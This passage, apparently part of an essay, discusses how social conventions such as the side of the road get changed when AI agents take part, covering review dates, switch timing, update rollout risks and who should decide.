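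If agents must follow the current convention until someone calls a switch, and nobody is likely to call one, the rule keeps a bad convention in place indefinitely. Setting a date to review the convention would reduce this problem, especially if a trial in a separate zone had provided evidence by then. A review date would not help much if people disagreed about which convention was better for them, as they might about who should yield.

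AI agents have better reason to wait for people than to switch first. The last objection is that they should go first because software can change overnight and habits cannot. But if agents change sides of the road before people do, every meeting between a person and an agent is a mismatch. Because software can change so quickly, agents can keep the human convention until the last minute and then switch without lapses. If half of the drivers in the one-day example were AI agents that never lapsed, the switch would cause about 0.4 days' worth of mismatches instead of 0.8.

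This advantage depends on every agent receiving the update. Human lapses fade with practice, but a vehicle that missed the update would keep driving on the old side until someone noticed. Developers could prevent this by programming vehicles not to start without the update. They would also have to test the software thoroughly in a closed area, because they could not release it to a few vehicles on public roads first, as they might with an ordinary update.

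### Who may decide

A parliament or government should decide which side of the road people drive on, because it can set one date for everyone who uses the same roads. Legal power alone may not be enough to change a convention. Earlier bans on footbinding failed, and the 1912 ban succeeded in many places after reformers had spent decades changing opinion. A government should also consult the people who will bear the risk, which Samoa's government did not do.

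A company with enough AI agents to exceed the critical mass could overturn a convention without asking the people affected, whose interests may differ from its own. Immorlica and colleagues show that two firms can gain by making their technologies partly compatible in order to keep out a third. The developer of an established AI agent could likewise make it just compatible enough with a rival's convention that its own users have no reason to switch, even if the rival's convention is better. These risks are a reason not to let developers alone decide conventions that affect the public.

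In a small group, such as an office with one AI assistant, the people who work with the agent can decide for themselves which convention to use. The developer's job is to build an agent that can learn the group's convention and keep to it, even if thousands of other offices use a different one.

No authority sets the meaning of most words or the size of a polite gap in traffic, so nobody can announce a date for changing them. People change these conventions gradually, and AI agents that conform to them will need regular retraining to keep up. As AI agents become common, developers will also have to check whether the human habits they record are still people's own or were picked up from the agents.
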